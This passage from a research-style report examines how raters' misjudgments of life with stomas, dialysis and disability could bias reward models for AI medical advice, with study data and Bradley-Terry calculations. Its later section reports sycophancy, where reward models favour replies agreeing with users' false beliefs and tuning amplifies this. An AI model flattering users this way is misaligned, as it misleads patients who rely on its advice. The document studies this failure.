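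A gap of 0.11 can reverse a decision. The woman with rectal cancer has an 80% chance of surviving five years with the operation and a 70% chance without it. If life without a stoma counts as 1, the operation scores 0.8 × 0.915 = 0.73 using the value from patients who have a colostomy, but 0.8 × 0.804 = 0.64 using the value from patients who don't. The alternative scores 0.70, so the operation is the better choice only with the first value. Boyd and colleagues compared surgery and radiotherapy in a similar calculation and found that the result depended substantially on whose values they used.

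The result also depends on the method. In *Misremembering colostomies?* (2006), people with a colostomy valued it at 0.84 by time trade-off, which would put the operation at 0.67, just below the alternative. But bowel cancer patients without a stoma aren't in full health either. In one study in the systematic review, they averaged 0.870 on a health questionnaire, compared with 0.836 for patients with a stoma. With those figures, the operation again scores higher than the alternative, at 0.67 to 0.61.

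The gap varies by condition. The table adds time trade-off values from the systematic review and from *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease*, which concerns an inflammatory bowel disease. The patients in these studies had the disease, but not always the form of it they were valuing.

| State of health | Patients | General public |
|---|---|---|
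| Colostomy | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Crohn's disease, severe | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Crohn's disease, severe with fistulas | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Crohn's disease, mild | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Crohn's disease, mild with fistulas | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Colon cancer in remission | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Chemotherapy without nerve damage | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Chemotherapy with severe nerve damage | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Colon cancer that has spread, stable | 0.40 | 0.51 |
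| Colon cancer that has spread, worsening | 0.37 | 0.21 |

Patients and the public agree about mild states of health but mostly disagree about severe ones. *Influence of response shift and disposition on patient-reported outcomes* also reports signs that their disagreement is larger for worse states. If raters resemble the public, they may judge advice about mild illness soundly but advice about severe illness too gloomily.

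The exception is stable cancer that has spread, which patients valued lower than the public did. This reversal may be real, because people who have had cancer may better understand what its spread means. It may also be an error, since the text of the systematic review describes patients' values for such cancer as higher than the public's.

### Values taken from experience

Agencies that decide which treatments to fund have mostly used values from members of the public who imagined being in each state of health. Researchers commonly describe these states with the EQ-5D, a questionnaire that covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In its older version, people report no, some or severe problems in each area, which makes 243 possible combinations. A formula called a value set turns each combination into a health-state value.

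Svedbom, Borgstöm and colleagues (2022), in *An experience- and preference-based EQ-5D-3L value set*, built such a formula from people's valuations of their own health. They followed 4,683 patients in ten countries for up to 18 months after a fracture of the kind osteoporosis causes, and collected 12,954 time trade-off values. Their formula starts at 0.932 and subtracts an amount for each problem. Severe anxiety or depression lowers the value by 0.135, more than any other problem, while severe mobility problems lower it by 0.055. The worst possible state still has a value of 0.446.

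These values agreed well with the only earlier set of this kind, from a Swedish survey in which people valued their own health by time trade-off. They agreed poorly with every set based on imagined health. Svedbom and colleagues conclude that whether people have experienced a state matters more than which country they live in. Part of the disagreement comes from the method, though, because their patients could not rate a state as worse than death (a value below 0). Many patients also gave no time trade-off answer and may have differed from those who did.

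Teni and colleagues found a similar emphasis on mental health in data on 172,070 patients from nine Swedish registers, covering conditions from hip replacement to heart failure. In most of the patient groups, as in the general population, anxiety and depression lowered people's ratings of their own health more than problems in any other area. A rater who reads that a user can no longer walk far may focus on that, when the user's mood would be a better guide to how good their life is.

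### Are the healthy wrong, or do the patients exaggerate?

All these values depend on what people say when asked to sum up a condition. Patients who are miserable most of the day might still give cheerful summaries out of politeness or pride, or because they remember the good moments best.

In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005), 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education carried handheld computers for a week. The patients spent about three hours, three times a week, connected to a machine that filtered their blood. The computers beeped at random moments, roughly every 90 minutes, and participants rated how they had felt just before, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Patients gave 39 ratings on average, and healthy people gave 43.

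The patients felt good more than bad, with an average mood of 0.70. The healthy people's average was 0.83, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The study could reliably have detected a difference of 0.23, so a large effect of dialysis on mood is unlikely, but a small one is quite possible. At the end of the week, the healthy people read a description of a dialysis patient's life and estimated how they would feel if they had lived that way for at least a year. Their average estimate was −0.38, which means they expected to feel bad more than good.

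When the patients recalled the week, their average was 0.70, exactly what they had reported at the time, so they did not exaggerate. The healthy people recalled 0.60 but had reported 0.83. If the same negative bias affected their estimates for the patients, it would account for 0.23 points of their error of 1.08, or about a fifth. Most of the rest looks like misprediction, though some other explanations need ruling out.

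Patients and healthy people may use rating scales differently. A patient may call a moment "very pleasant" that a healthy person would call only "slightly pleasant". Riis and colleagues cannot exclude this explanation but doubt it, because related research found a larger gap when the points on the scale were precisely defined. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2006), in *It must be awful for them*, give the problem more weight and argue that ratings are inconsistent across groups and tasks because people interpret scales differently. Differences in what people mean by words like "pleasant" cannot easily explain the gaps found with the time trade-off or standard gamble, where people choose between lengths of life or levels of risk.

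Those methods have a weakness too, because some people refuse to trade. In the Crohn's study, 30% of patients would not give up any time to avoid severe disease, compared with 10% of the public. Some of these patients may find severe disease quite bearable. Others may be unwilling to bargain over how long they live, and their answers would raise the patients' average without measuring how they feel.

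Healthy people and patients may picture a condition differently. A healthy person asked about dialysis, for example, may imagine something much worse than what most patients have. Riis and colleagues gave patients the same description that healthy people received. The patients expected an average mood of 0.63 in the life it described, close to the 0.61 they gave for their own typical week, so the description was fair. In *Sensitivity and perspective in the valuation of health status*, dialysis patients also valued the same hypothetical states more highly than students did. A shared description therefore doesn't close the gap, although healthy readers may still fill in the details differently. For a rater, this would hardly be an alternative to misprediction, since imagining the wrong details is one way of making a wrong forecast.

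Studies of patients can miss the worst-off, because people who are very ill or depressed may decline to take part, drop out or die. Only 35% of the eligible dialysis patients agreed to join the study. Riis and colleagues gave a short questionnaire to most of those who declined, and the 79% who answered reported an average mood of 0.74, slightly above the participants' 0.70. Patients who began the study but did not finish averaged 0.69. These checks make it unlikely that most of the patients who declined or dropped out were miserable. The checks don't cover patients with dementia, whom the researchers excluded, or those who had already died or stopped treatment.

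There is therefore good evidence of misprediction for dialysis, and the error is strikingly large. But people care about more than their mood. The patients rated their health far worse than the healthy people rated theirs, and someone may reasonably mind losing freedom or a career even if their average mood recovers.

### Experience is only a partial cure

Hiring raters who have had the condition probably wouldn't solve the problem. The patients in the dialysis study knew how they felt, but they thought they would have averaged 1.16 if their kidneys had never failed, while healthy people averaged only 0.83. The patients seemed unaware of how far they had adapted, and they would probably overestimate how much a cure would improve someone else's mood.

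People who have recovered from a condition may be even less reliable judges of it. *Misremembering colostomies?* compared 95 people who had a colostomy with 100 whose colostomy had been reversed and 567 members of the public. On a time trade-off measure, former patients valued life with a colostomy at 0.64, almost the same as the public and far lower than current patients did. The researchers suggest that former patients relied on a theory of how a colostomy must affect a person's life rather than on memories of having one.

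Alternatively, having a reversible colostomy may really be worse while it lasts, and only people with a reversible one can become former patients.

### Permanent and temporary stomas

In *Happily Hopeless* (2009), Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed people who had just had stoma surgery at a hospital in Michigan. The stoma was potentially reversible for 41 of them and permanent for 30. The patients filled in questionnaires one week, one month and six months after leaving hospital.

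| | One week | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (1–7), permanent stoma | 4.06 | 4.52 |
| Life satisfaction (1–7), reversible stoma | 4.44 | 3.95 |
| Quality of life (0–10), permanent stoma | 5.57 | 6.89 |
| Quality of life (0–10), reversible stoma | 5.80 | 5.29 |

The people with permanent stomas became more satisfied over time, while satisfaction fell slightly among those with reversible ones. That fall was small enough to be chance, but the difference between the two groups' trends was not. Both groups had similar trouble with leaks and other symptoms, which bothered them slightly more over time, so the permanent group's improvement did not come from the stoma becoming less of a nuisance.

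Smith and colleagues think that hope makes it harder to adapt. People who expect to get their old life back may put off getting used to the new one, or keep comparing the two. A rater would probably assume instead that a temporary condition is easier to bear, and prefer a reply that tells the user to hold on because it will soon be over.

The study is small and lost participants unevenly. Only 33 people gave usable answers at both one week and six months, 14 of them with reversible stomas. By six months, 13 people in the reversible group had had their stomas reversed, and the researchers excluded their later scores. The group's six-month figure therefore comes only from people who were still waiting, some of whom may have had complications or delays. The permanent group also included more cancer patients, who may have felt growing relief at being alive, although the researchers adjusted for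 the reason for surgery. The result gives good reason to doubt that temporary conditions are always easier, but it is weak evidence that hope itself does harm.

### What national surveys show about disability

Studies that recruit patients in hospitals usually begin after the illness has started, so they cannot compare patients with how they were before it. National panel surveys allow this comparison because they question the same people every year, whatever happens to them.

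Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, used a British survey that asked people to rate their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7. They counted people as disabled only if long-term sickness or disability kept them from working. They classed these people as moderately disabled if they could manage things like housework, stairs and dressing, and as severely disabled if they were unable to do one or more of them. People without a disability averaged 5.28, moderately disabled people 4.69 and severely disabled people 4.05.

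The survey had at least five consecutive years of answers from 61 people who became disabled. Their average answer was about 4.8 in the two years before the disability, 3.7 in the year they first reported it and 4.1 two years later. By then they had regained a little over a third of what they had lost.

With the larger sample, Oswald and Powdthavee estimated how much the loss of satisfaction from a disability shrank after someone had lived with it for three years. The loss fell from about 0.4 points to 0.2 for moderate disability and from 0.6 to 0.4 for severe disability, which they describe as roughly 50% and 30% adaptation. When they included only people who had answered every year, they estimated almost complete adaptation for moderate disability and more than 60% for severe disability.

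The psychologist Richard Lucas analysed the same British and German surveys and concluded in 2007 that people hardly adapt to disability. The disagreement seems to come from the statistical methods. Oswald and Powdthavee found adaptation when they compared each person only with the same person at other times, but not when they used a method that also compares different people. The second method can mislead if people who stay disabled for years were less satisfied to begin with, because their low scores then look like a failure to recover. This favours the within-person estimates, but Oswald and Powdthavee could not fully explain the difference from Lucas's results, and they call their figures illustrative.

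Some of the apparent adaptation may also be physical recovery. Some people who still call themselves disabled after three years may have regained some function, though others will have got worse. It seems less of a problem that the worst-off people may have dropped out of the survey, since becoming disabled did not make people significantly more likely to leave it the next year.

Even the more optimistic estimates for severe disability include a lasting loss, but this need not contradict the dialysis study, because the two measured different things. Riis and colleagues asked patients about their mood at random moments, while people in the national surveys judged their lives as a whole. Many of the dialysis patients could also still work and travel, whereas everyone Oswald and Powdthavee counted as disabled was unable to work. The dialysis study also didn't record how patients had felt before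 their kidneys failed.

### Where people adapt poorly

A 1978 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues found that people paralysed in accidents were significantly less satisfied than the comparison group, though its samples were tiny. Popular accounts often cite the study as proof that such people end up as happy as anyone else, but Oswald and Powdthavee point out that it did not show this.

How much well-being changes after a disability begins depends a lot on the disability's severity. Poole (2022) followed working-age people in a later British survey from 2009 to 2018, and found that severity explained more of this change than anything else he examined. He measured severity by the number of areas of life in which people had substantial difficulty. A rater who has learned that "people adapt" and applies this equally to a bad knee and to the loss of independent movement will favour replies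 that are too cheerful about the loss of movement.

The kind of problem matters too. In the fracture study, mobility problems and severe pain lowered the value patients gave their health more in the first two weeks than later. Severe problems with self-care, difficulty with usual activities, and severe anxiety or depression lowered it more later on. Svedbom and colleagues suspect that people who imagine a condition judge it as if it had just begun. If so, they would overestimate the lasting harm of being unable to get about and underestimate that of being unable to work, wash or dress. The pattern needs confirmation in people with stable conditions, because the patients' health was changing quickly during the study and few had severe mobility problems after the first weeks.

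Outside health, Oswald and Powdthavee cite evidence that people adapt to divorce but not to unemployment. If so, a rater could reasonably favor a reply that reassures someone afraid of ending a marriage, but should be warier of one that tells a user to quit a job without having another.

People who have just become disabled can overestimate how far they will adapt. *After Adversity Strikes* (Peeters, Smith and colleagues, 2012) describes two studies in which patients with new disabilities expected significant improvement in all three areas they were asked about, but reported little. Healthy people in the dialysis study underestimated adaptation instead. A user who gives a thumbs up to an encouraging reply a week after an amputation may be expecting to adapt more than they will, while a paid annotator reading the same conversation expects too little adaptation.

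Even where average well-being recovers, serious difficulties can remain. *Psychosocial effects and quality of life after stoma surgery* (Yeniğűn Akbulut and Ilgaz, 2026) combined 36 interview-based studies of 1,736 people with permanent stomas after bowel cancer. People described shame, broken sleep, trouble with sex and withdrawal from social life, and some still struggled to accept the stoma years later. In some of the studies, Muslims found it hard to feel clean enough to pray. Interviews about difficulties will find some, and they cannot show how common each one is. But a reply promising the woman with rectal cancer that she would soon forget her stoma would be wrong for many patients, and a rater who had read only the averages might reward it.

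### What physicians expect

A survey of 714 practising US physicians found that more than 80% thought people with significant disabilities have a worse quality of life than other people, according to Harvard Gazette's *Doctors share views on patients with disability*. Only 40.7% were very confident they could give disabled patients the same quality of care as other patients. Lisa Iezzoni, who led the study and has multiple sclerosis, said the answers show "erroneous assumptions" about disabled people's lives, and that most disabled people do not see their lives as tragic.

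The survey alone does not show that the physicians were wrong. They said that quality of life was worse, and severely disabled people in the British survey rated their lives, on average, more than a point lower out of 7. The physicians would be wrong if they misjudged how much worse it was, or if they assumed that the average applied to the patient in front of them. The Gazette gives an example of the second error. Many surgeons assume that women in wheelchairs who have early breast cancer will want the whole breast removed, because they think these women do not care about their appearance.

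Studies that compare physicians' values with patients' are more informative, but their results differ. In the study by Boyd and colleagues, physicians and surgeons who specialised in rectal cancer gave a colostomy high values, as did patients who had one. These specialists had presumably seen many people live with a colostomy. But in a study of recurrent rectal cancer, which the systematic review also covers, health professionals gave lower values than patients did, at 0.69 versus 0.83 for surgery to remove the cancer and 0.50 versus 0.78 for pain and complications.

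Professionals can also misjudge what makes a condition hard. *Patient and healthcare professional perceptions of colostomy‐related problems* surveyed 156 surgeons, nurses, trainees and medical students, who were asked to pick the seven problems that most harm the lives of people with a colostomy. Nearly 80% chose having to change the bag often, which is not one of the seven problems in a score built from patients' own answers. Only 30% chose stool consistency, which is part of that score. When respondents ranked patients' answers by how much harm each reflected, about half of them matched the patients' ranking poorly.

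A physician who writes rubrics for many conditions may therefore be accurate about colostomies and far too gloomy about the pain of recurrent cancer.

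## Arguments over whose judgement of a condition should count

Health professionals valued the pain and complications of recurrent rectal cancer at 0.50, and patients valued them at 0.78. The professionals were too gloomy only if the patients were right, and philosophers and health economists disagree about whether to defer to patients. Some would judge a condition by how people feel from moment to moment, and others by what people with the condition think of their lives, what informed outsiders think, or what the person facing the decision values now. A rater's prediction can be right by one standard and wrong by another.

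### Feelings as people live them

Health economists multiply years of life by health-state values to get quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. In *QALYs Versus Experience* (2008), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman objects that these values come from people's choices, so they measure how much people want something rather than how good or bad it feels while it lasts. He argues that a sighted person's answer to a time trade-off question about blindness mostly reflects their fear of going blind.

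Asking people about a condition also makes them think about it, and they then picture a patient who is thinking about it too. Kahneman calls this the focusing illusion, which is closely related to focalism. Someone who is paralysed still laughs at jokes and enjoys meals. According to Kahneman, paraplegics are in a reasonably good mood more than half the time within a month of the accident.

People's memories and choices are unreliable too. In one of Kahneman's experiments, volunteers held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds in one trial. In another, they kept it in for 30 seconds longer while the water warmed by one degree. When they had to repeat one of the trials, up to 80% chose the longer one, which included all the pain of the shorter one and some extra, but ended more mildly. If people will choose more pain over less, their choices are a doubtful guide to what is good for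 them. Kahneman originally proposed adding up feelings moment by moment, so that an hour of misery counts for more than a minute. Dolan and Kahneman (2008), in *Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health*, argue that preferences are unlikely to yield meaningful data on how experiences feel.

Chronic pain and depression still look severe by this standard because they hold people's attention, which makes them hard to adapt to. Kahneman estimates that the 10% of people who suffer most account for about 40% of all the time spent suffering.

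By the time of the lecture, however, Kahneman no longer believed that lived feelings were enough. People also care about how they judge their lives on reflection, and this judgement correlates at only about 0.4 with their moment-to-moment happiness. He concluded that both matter and that no single number can express how good a state of health is. The survey study *Thinking about it* raises a related difficulty: people would often give up a lot of life expectancy to relieve conditions to which their feelings seem largely to adapt. In its 1,173 US surveys, time trade-off answers were related to how often and how intensely people had negative thoughts about their health.

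### The judgement of people who live with a condition

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes relies on what disabled people say about their own lives. In *Precis of The Minority Body*, which summarises her 2016 book on physical disability, she defends a "mere-difference" view, that being disabled does not by itself make a life better or worse. She also accepts that a disability can make a particular life worse, depending on what else is in that life, and that some harms would remain even in a much more inclusive society.

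Disabled people know what outsiders have to guess, which is the obvious reason to listen to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026), fifty years of research and testimony have put it beyond serious dispute that a great many disabled people lead rich and rewarding lives. Most philosophers now argue about whether disability is likely to make life at least slightly worse. For a rater, the size of the loss matters more than its likelihood, because a reply that describes a small loss as a catastrophe is misleading even if the loss is nearly certain.

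The evidence does not fully support either side of the philosophical debate. In *How Disability Affects Well-being* (Blog of the APA, 2025), the philosopher Avram Hiller reports from his review of the research that disabled people have lower well-being on average than other people, but that their well-being is typically still good. Prejudice and barriers explain only part of the difference. Well-being also varies greatly between disabilities. Adults born with cerebral palsy or spina bifida do about as well as non-disabled adults, while people with spinal cord injuries do considerably worse on average than people with schizophrenia. Hiller doubts that it is useful to ask how disability as a whole affects well-being.

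### Contentment and lowered hopes

Patients may be content because they have stopped hoping for anything better. In *The Standard of Living* (1985), the economist Amartya Sen imagines a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion or propaganda has taught to be satisfied. Sen denies that the man is doing well just because he is happy. Asking what the man wants would not help either, since people with little hope learn to want little. Sen would look instead at what people are able to do and be, such as being well nourished or appearing in public without shame.

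In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Nussbaum describes Vasanti, who stayed in an abusive marriage for years. Vasanti found the abuse painful and bad but seems to have thought of it as part of a woman's lot. She eventually left and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police. Her later views are a good reason to distrust her earlier acceptance.

Philosophers call attitudes like these adaptive preferences. According to Begon's *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, the classic account comes from Jon Elster, who modelled it on the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox goes wrong by fooling himself without noticing. He would have been rational if he had deliberately cultivated a taste for fruit that hung lower. Begon points out that many of the people Sen describes know that they are suffering and work hard to suppress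 it, so they are not fooling themselves.

In their review of Barnes's *The Minority Body*, Campbell and Stramondo describe how she answers the charge that disabled people's contentment is adaptive. She starts from Sen and Nussbaum's version, in which a preference is adaptive if it results from limited options and is for something worse than it could be. Barnes replies that men cannot become pregnant or breastfeed, yet nobody distrusts a man who is content with that, so limited options alone are no reason to distrust a preference. She also argues that calling a disabled person's situation worse than it could be assumes the point in dispute, and that dismissing what disabled people say because they belong to a stigmatised group does them an injustice.

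Campbell and Stramondo agree with most of this but think that if nobody may assume that disabled people's preferences are adaptive, nobody may assume that they aren't either. Testimony then cannot settle whether disability is harmful, and neither can measuring people's moods, because someone who has given up hope may also feel fine.

The colostomy research shows how hard it is to tell adaptive preferences from sound judgement. Former patients valued life with a colostomy far lower than current patients did, and the researchers suspected that the former patients misremembered it. But Vasanti also judged her marriage more harshly after leaving it, without any suggestion that she misremembered it. These valuations alone cannot show whether former patients have forgotten how well they coped or can now admit how bad it was.

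Begon adds that people who judge their own well-being reliably may still misjudge what society owes them. Suppose a user who has lost the use of his legs asks whether to appeal against an insurer's refusal to pay for a powered wheelchair. Even if a rater correctly believes that most people in the user's position come to live good lives, the rater would be wrong to reward a reply that tells him not to appeal because he will adapt.

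### Kinds of adaptation

Menzel, Dolan and colleagues (2002), in *The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation*, tried to separate the kinds of adaptation that should count from those that should not. Brazier (2005) summarises their result in *Evaluating the "Disability Paradox" in Conjunction with Resource Allocation*. Learning new skills, taking up different activities and changing one's goals are reasons to trust patients' values, while denying the illness, forgetting what full health is like and expecting less of life are reasons to doubt them.

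A questionnaire that asks people only how satisfied they are would not distinguish those who have improved their lives from those who no longer notice what they have lost. A woman who learns to change her stoma bag in two minutes has made her life better, and so has one who gives up swimming and comes to love gardening. A woman who has forgotten what an unbroken night's sleep is like may report the same contentment despite her loss.

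Observers may disagree about whether an injured runner who takes up chess has found new goals or lowered their expectations. Menzel and colleagues do not think such doubts justify ignoring patients' judgements. Brazier reports that they found many philosophical arguments about contented slaves and entrenched deprivation to have little relevance to health, partly because patients who have adapted to an illness might still choose full health if they could.

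Menzel and colleagues conclude that neither patients' values nor those of people imagining the condition should be used alone. They argue that even if the public should have the final say over how a health system spends its money, the public must first understand how patients value their own lives. Stolk and van Nooten (2005) respond in *Values for Resource Allocation Should Expose the Adaptation Process, Not the Outcome* that the values should show how patients adapt rather than the outcome of that adaptation.

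### Outsiders who know the facts

Health economists who favour using the public's valuations of health conditions argue that taxpayers should have a say in what the health system buys because they fund it. They add that members of the public are easier to recruit than patients and less biased, since patients have an interest in the result. Members of the public may also notice losses that patients have learned to overlook.

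The taxpayer argument matters little for advice to a single patient, who has to live with the result. The argument about bias is more relevant, but it requires outsiders to know what the condition is like. *Sick but satisfied* (Dolan, Kavetsos and Tsuchiya, 2013) criticises the usual surveys for describing a state of health without indicating what it is like to live in it.

Powell, Karimi and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothetical versus experienced health state valuation*, asked members of the UK public whose judgement of a condition should count. They ran six focus groups of five people each in Sheffield. Participants first imagined living for ten years in each of two states, one with mainly physical problems and one that included anxiety or depression, and judged how each would affect aspects of their lives such as enjoyment, relationships and independence. The researchers then showed them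 how other members of the public and patients had answered. The public had overestimated the effects of the physical problems and underestimated those of the mental ones.

The gap did not surprise the participants, but most had not known that imagined answers helped determine which treatments the health service funds. Many criticised this practice, and one compared it to asking people who don't own a Porsche what it is like to drive one. Participants generally thought the patients' answers were more accurate, though some worried that patients might exaggerate or have a vested interest. Many had found the mental health problems harder to imagine than the physical ones.

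Participants did not settle on a single solution. One proposed giving half the weight to the public and a quarter each to patients and to carers or relatives. Most favoured giving the public more information, as long as it informed people without influencing them. By this they meant facts and examples of daily life rather than emotional appeals. Yet some would not change their own answers after seeing the patients', even though they considered the patients better judges. Raters may react in the same way if a developer only tells them that patients disagree.

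Thirty people in one city cannot represent the country. They also heard in the presentation that the public had "overestimated" and "underestimated" the effects, which may have encouraged them to see the public as wrong.

### The user's own values

When a patient asks an assistant for advice, there is a strong case for judging the reply by what she herself cares about. It is her life, and averages across other people may hide what matters most to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two life-saving procedures. One always leaves the patient with moderately restricted movement. The other has no effect or a slightly positive effect on well-being in 98% of cases, but causes total paralysis and severe chronic pain in the remaining 2%. The two procedures may do about the same harm on average, but a cautious patient and a bold one could reasonably choose differently.

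But a patient's present wishes may also rest on mistaken forecasts. If she refuses a stoma only because she wrongly believes she would never leave the house again, following her wishes would not serve her values. Sen suggests that what a person would value "on serious and fearless reflection" is a better test than present desire.

The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that reflection is always enough. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she argues that some experiences teach people something they could not have learned in any other way and change what they care about most. Her main example is becoming a parent. People usually make big decisions by imagining how each possible future would feel. Paul argues that they cannot know beforehand what such an experience will be like, and that even if they could, they would be judging it by preferences they may no longer have afterwards. She thinks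 statistics would not solve the problem, because a choice based only on them would not be authentic. She suggests that people instead ask themselves whether they want to discover what the new life is like.

If a permanent stoma is a transformative experience, neither the patient nor a rater without one could judge its value by imagining it. Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, tested whether people's forecasts are worse for such experiences. They classed an experience as transformative if it was new in kind and likely to change people's preferences. They went through the 84 studies that Levine and colleagues had pooled and excluded those that did not ask about happiness in general or did not fit their categories. That left four studies of transformative experiences, with 926 people, and 44 studies of other experiences,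 with 4,104 people.

The average forecasting error was 0.71 standard deviations for transformative experiences and 0.70 for other experiences. A further test showed the difference was smaller than 0.24, which Mathony and Messerli had chosen as the smallest difference that would matter. They conclude that people are equally bad at predicting both kinds of experience, so the transformative kind cannot be the source of the forecasting errors.

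This is some evidence against Paul, but it comes from only four studies. The statistical test also seems to have treated each participant, rather than each study, as a separate piece of evidence, which makes the result look more precise than it is. Mathony and Messerli measured only the size of each error so that overestimates and underestimates would not cancel out, but this means their averages do not show whether people err in a consistent direction. Paul could also reply that she means more than happiness by the value of an experience, since someone may want to know what parenthood is like even if it makes them less happy. Mathony and Messerli answer that this wish to discover is her proposed solution and has no bearing on whether people can imagine the experience.

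### Where the standards agree and where they part

Some predictions are wrong by every standard. Suppose a rater falsely believes that a stoma bag leaks several times a day for nearly everyone who has one. Patients' moods will not reflect constant leaks, people with stomas will say their bags don't leak that often, and an informed outsider would know that the belief is false. A user who decides by her own values also needs to know how often the bag leaks.

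Beliefs about feelings can be false in the same way. Healthy people expected dialysis patients to feel bad more than good, but the patients reported the opposite. Even someone who thinks mood matters little can accept that this prediction was wrong. Raters can also be too optimistic by any standard, for example if they assume that people get used to severe depression as they might to a stiff knee.

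The standards diverge when people have the facts right but weigh them differently. Kahneman reports that in the colostomy study, current patients, former patients and healthy people were all in much the same mood. Yet current patients valued life with a colostomy at 0.84, which means they would have given up 1.6 years out of ten to live without one.

This difference can determine whether the operation is the better choice for the woman with rectal cancer. If only mood counts, and the stoma leaves her mood unchanged, the operation scores higher, at 0.80 to 0.70. With the patients' value of 0.84, it scores slightly lower, at 0.67 to 0.70. Two raters could therefore prefer opposite replies even if both predict her future accurately.

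Her own values might differ again. If she would not feel clean enough to pray, she might value life with a stoma well below 0.84, even knowing that her mood would recover. A developer can correct false beliefs about leaks or moods without settling any of these disagreements. But before calling a rater's judgement distorted because it agrees with hers, the developer would have to explain why another standard should override her own.

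## Formal models of how a mistaken prediction enters the reward

Suppose a developer decides to judge advice by how good patients later find their lives, but raters underestimate this. The effect of their error on the assistant depends on how the training method models ratings. Most methods treat a rating as a noisy report of what the rater values. They have no separate term for what the rater expects to happen, so the reward model learns a mistaken expectation as if it were a value.

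Most work on this problem is mathematics and simulation. Only one of the studies below tested whether changing people's expectations changes their preferences, and it was about self-driving cars.

### Adding an error to the Bradley-Terry model

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each reply a score and uses the scores to calculate the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B:

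P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a and b are the scores of the two replies, and e is about 2.718. If the scores are equal, each reply has a 50% chance of being chosen. A reply that leads by 1 point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 3 points has a 95% chance. Training finds the scores that best fit the raters' choices.

To include mistaken predictions, we can split the score that a rater gives a reply into three parts:

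score = true value + shared error + individual error

The true value is the score the rater would give if they knew how the patient would fare. The shared error is the same for every rater. The individual error varies from rater to rater and averages zero.

Errors that vary between raters do little lasting harm. Suppose reply A is better than reply B by 0.4 points, and every rater misjudges the difference by a full point, half of them in A's favour and half in B's. The first half choose A 80% of the time and the second half 35%, so A wins 58% of comparisons overall, compared with 60% if nobody made a mistake. The reward model learns a lead of about 0.32 instead of 0.4. This lead is too small, but it still favours the better reply, and more ratings make that ranking more certain.

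An experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) supports this. Random noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 preference labels, yet learning followed the same trend as with noiseless labels, though slightly less closely. The paper suggests that the noise averages out but that this takes more samples.

An error that all raters share does not average out. If A's true lead is 0.4 points and every rater undervalues A by 1.2 points, the reward model learns a lead of 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8, as it would if raters knew all the facts and liked A that much less.

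Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, reach the same conclusion about a different source of error, and the algebra is the same whatever the cause. They hypothesise, but have not yet tested, that distressing work makes raters favour replies that offer immediate and unconditional validation.

Raters who resemble each other provide less information than the same number of independent raters. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. A developer who treats all 1,000 as independent will be far too confident in their average rating, whether or not the average is right.

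### The stoma example in numbers

Suppose the woman with rectal cancer would live for ten years after the operation. Those years are worth 9.2 years in full health at the lived value of 0.92, which comes from patients with a colostomy, but 8.0 at the imagined value of 0.80, which comes from patients without one. Suppose also that the other treatment is worth 8.8, an invented figure that accounts for both life without a bag and the greater risk that the cancer returns. One reply recommends the operation, the other recommends the alternative, and raters score each reply by the number of healthy years they expect her to have if she follows it.

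With the lived value, the reply recommending the operation scores 0.4 higher than the other reply, and a rater prefers it with probability 0.60. With the imagined value, it scores 0.8 lower, and the probability falls to 0.31. The table shows how often a majority of raters would choose that reply if their choices are otherwise independent.

| Number of raters | Majority for the operation, lived value | Majority for the operation, imagined value |
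|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 31% |
| 11 | 75% | 9% |
| 101 | 98% | less than 0.01% |

With the imagined value, more raters only make the wrong answer look more certain.

The percentages depend on how decisive raters are. If each healthy year counted for two points instead of one, the probabilities for a single rater would be 0.69 and 0.17, but the preferred reply in each case would not change.

A minority of mistaken raters can change the result because they favour the alternative more strongly than the others favour the operation. The operation loses its overall majority once about 34% of raters mistakenly use 0.80 and the rest use 0.92.

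Preference tuning can then enlarge the error. Developers usually reward an assistant for high-scoring replies but penalise it for moving too far from how it wrote before tuning. In the ideal case that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe, tuning multiplies the odds of one reply over another by e^(lead/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.2, another invented figure, and the assistant was equally likely to write either reply before tuning, it would recommend the operation 88% of the time after tuning on lived values and 2% after tuning on imagined ones.

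*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this step for sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with users' false beliefs. It proves that gentle tuning makes a trait more common if replies with the trait have a higher average reward than replies without it. Under strong tuning, a few replies with extremely high rewards can reverse the effect. The proof applies to any trait, including dwelling on permanent loss.

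The researchers also tested the idea on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. On roughly 30–40% of these prompts, publicly available reward models scored replies that agreed with the user higher, on average, than replies that corrected the mistake. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of many candidate replies, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others. This is good evidence that a biased reward changes behaviour in the predicted direction. But the bias was towards agreement, and the experiment did not trace it to particular raters' predictions.

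### Errors that leave the ranking unchanged

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the two replies' scores, so an error that affects both equally cancels out, as it did for the user choosing between two jobs. A rater who undervalues life with a stoma can still pick the better of two explanations of how to prevent leaks, but could provide bad data on whether to have a stoma.

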